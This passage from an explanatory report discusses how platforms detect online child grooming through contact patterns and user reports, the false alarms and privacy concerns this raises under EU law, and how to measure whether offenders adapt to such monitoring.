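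Lykousas and Patsakis didn't test how easily someone could fake these signals, so the difficulty has to be inferred from what offenders need. Account age is probably weak protection against an offender who is willing to wait. Changing contact patterns is likely to hinder an offender more, since approaching fewer children leaves fewer chances to succeed. However, an offender who already knows the child may show no unusual pattern. An offender can't rewrite another user's report but can pressure a child not to make one. Users also sometimes make false reports.

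These signals can also cause false alarms. A youth worker or a popular player may talk to many children, and many harmless accounts are new. A platform could reduce such mistakes by combining contact patterns with the text, but only if it tested the combination on people like these.

Monitoring contacts instead of words still raises a privacy problem, because a record of who talks to whom, and when, can reveal relationships even if nobody reads the messages. Companies may be able to collect such records on encrypted services, but the EU's new exemption excludes encrypted communications, so it gives no legal basis for using the records this way. Ignazio Marino, a member of the European Parliament quoted by Bertuzzi and Genovese, argued that any scanning of private messages should target specific suspects. Profiling every account to find those suspects would raise much the same objection, because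 it would mean monitoring people nobody suspects.

### Following adaptation over time

In their research review, An and colleagues criticise computational studies for often treating grooming as a static classification task and overlooking how it develops and adapts. They also found that standard measures work poorly for rare cases and cultural differences. Social scientists have paid more attention to how grooming works, but few of the studies in the review focused on its stages. Of 58 research aims, 25 concerned risk factors, 18 concerned offender profiles and only 5 concerned stages of behaviour.

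To find out whether offenders adapt to a monitor, a platform would have to track the same measures before and after introducing it. If the monitor's flags fell over several months while confirmed user reports stayed level, evasion would be a plausible explanation. If both fell, offenders might have left the platform, or children might have become less willing to report them. Introducing the monitor in some regions earlier than others would help separate its effects from general trends. Keeping the old monitor running in the background, without acting on its flags, would show whether the old and new monitors had begun to catch different cases.

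Any company that stopped scanning during the gap in EU law between April and July 2026 could also check whether users reported more grooming in that period, and whether the wording of confirmed cases changed once scanning resumed. The company would have to allow for school holidays, when children may spend more time online, and for offenders who didn't know that scanning had stopped.
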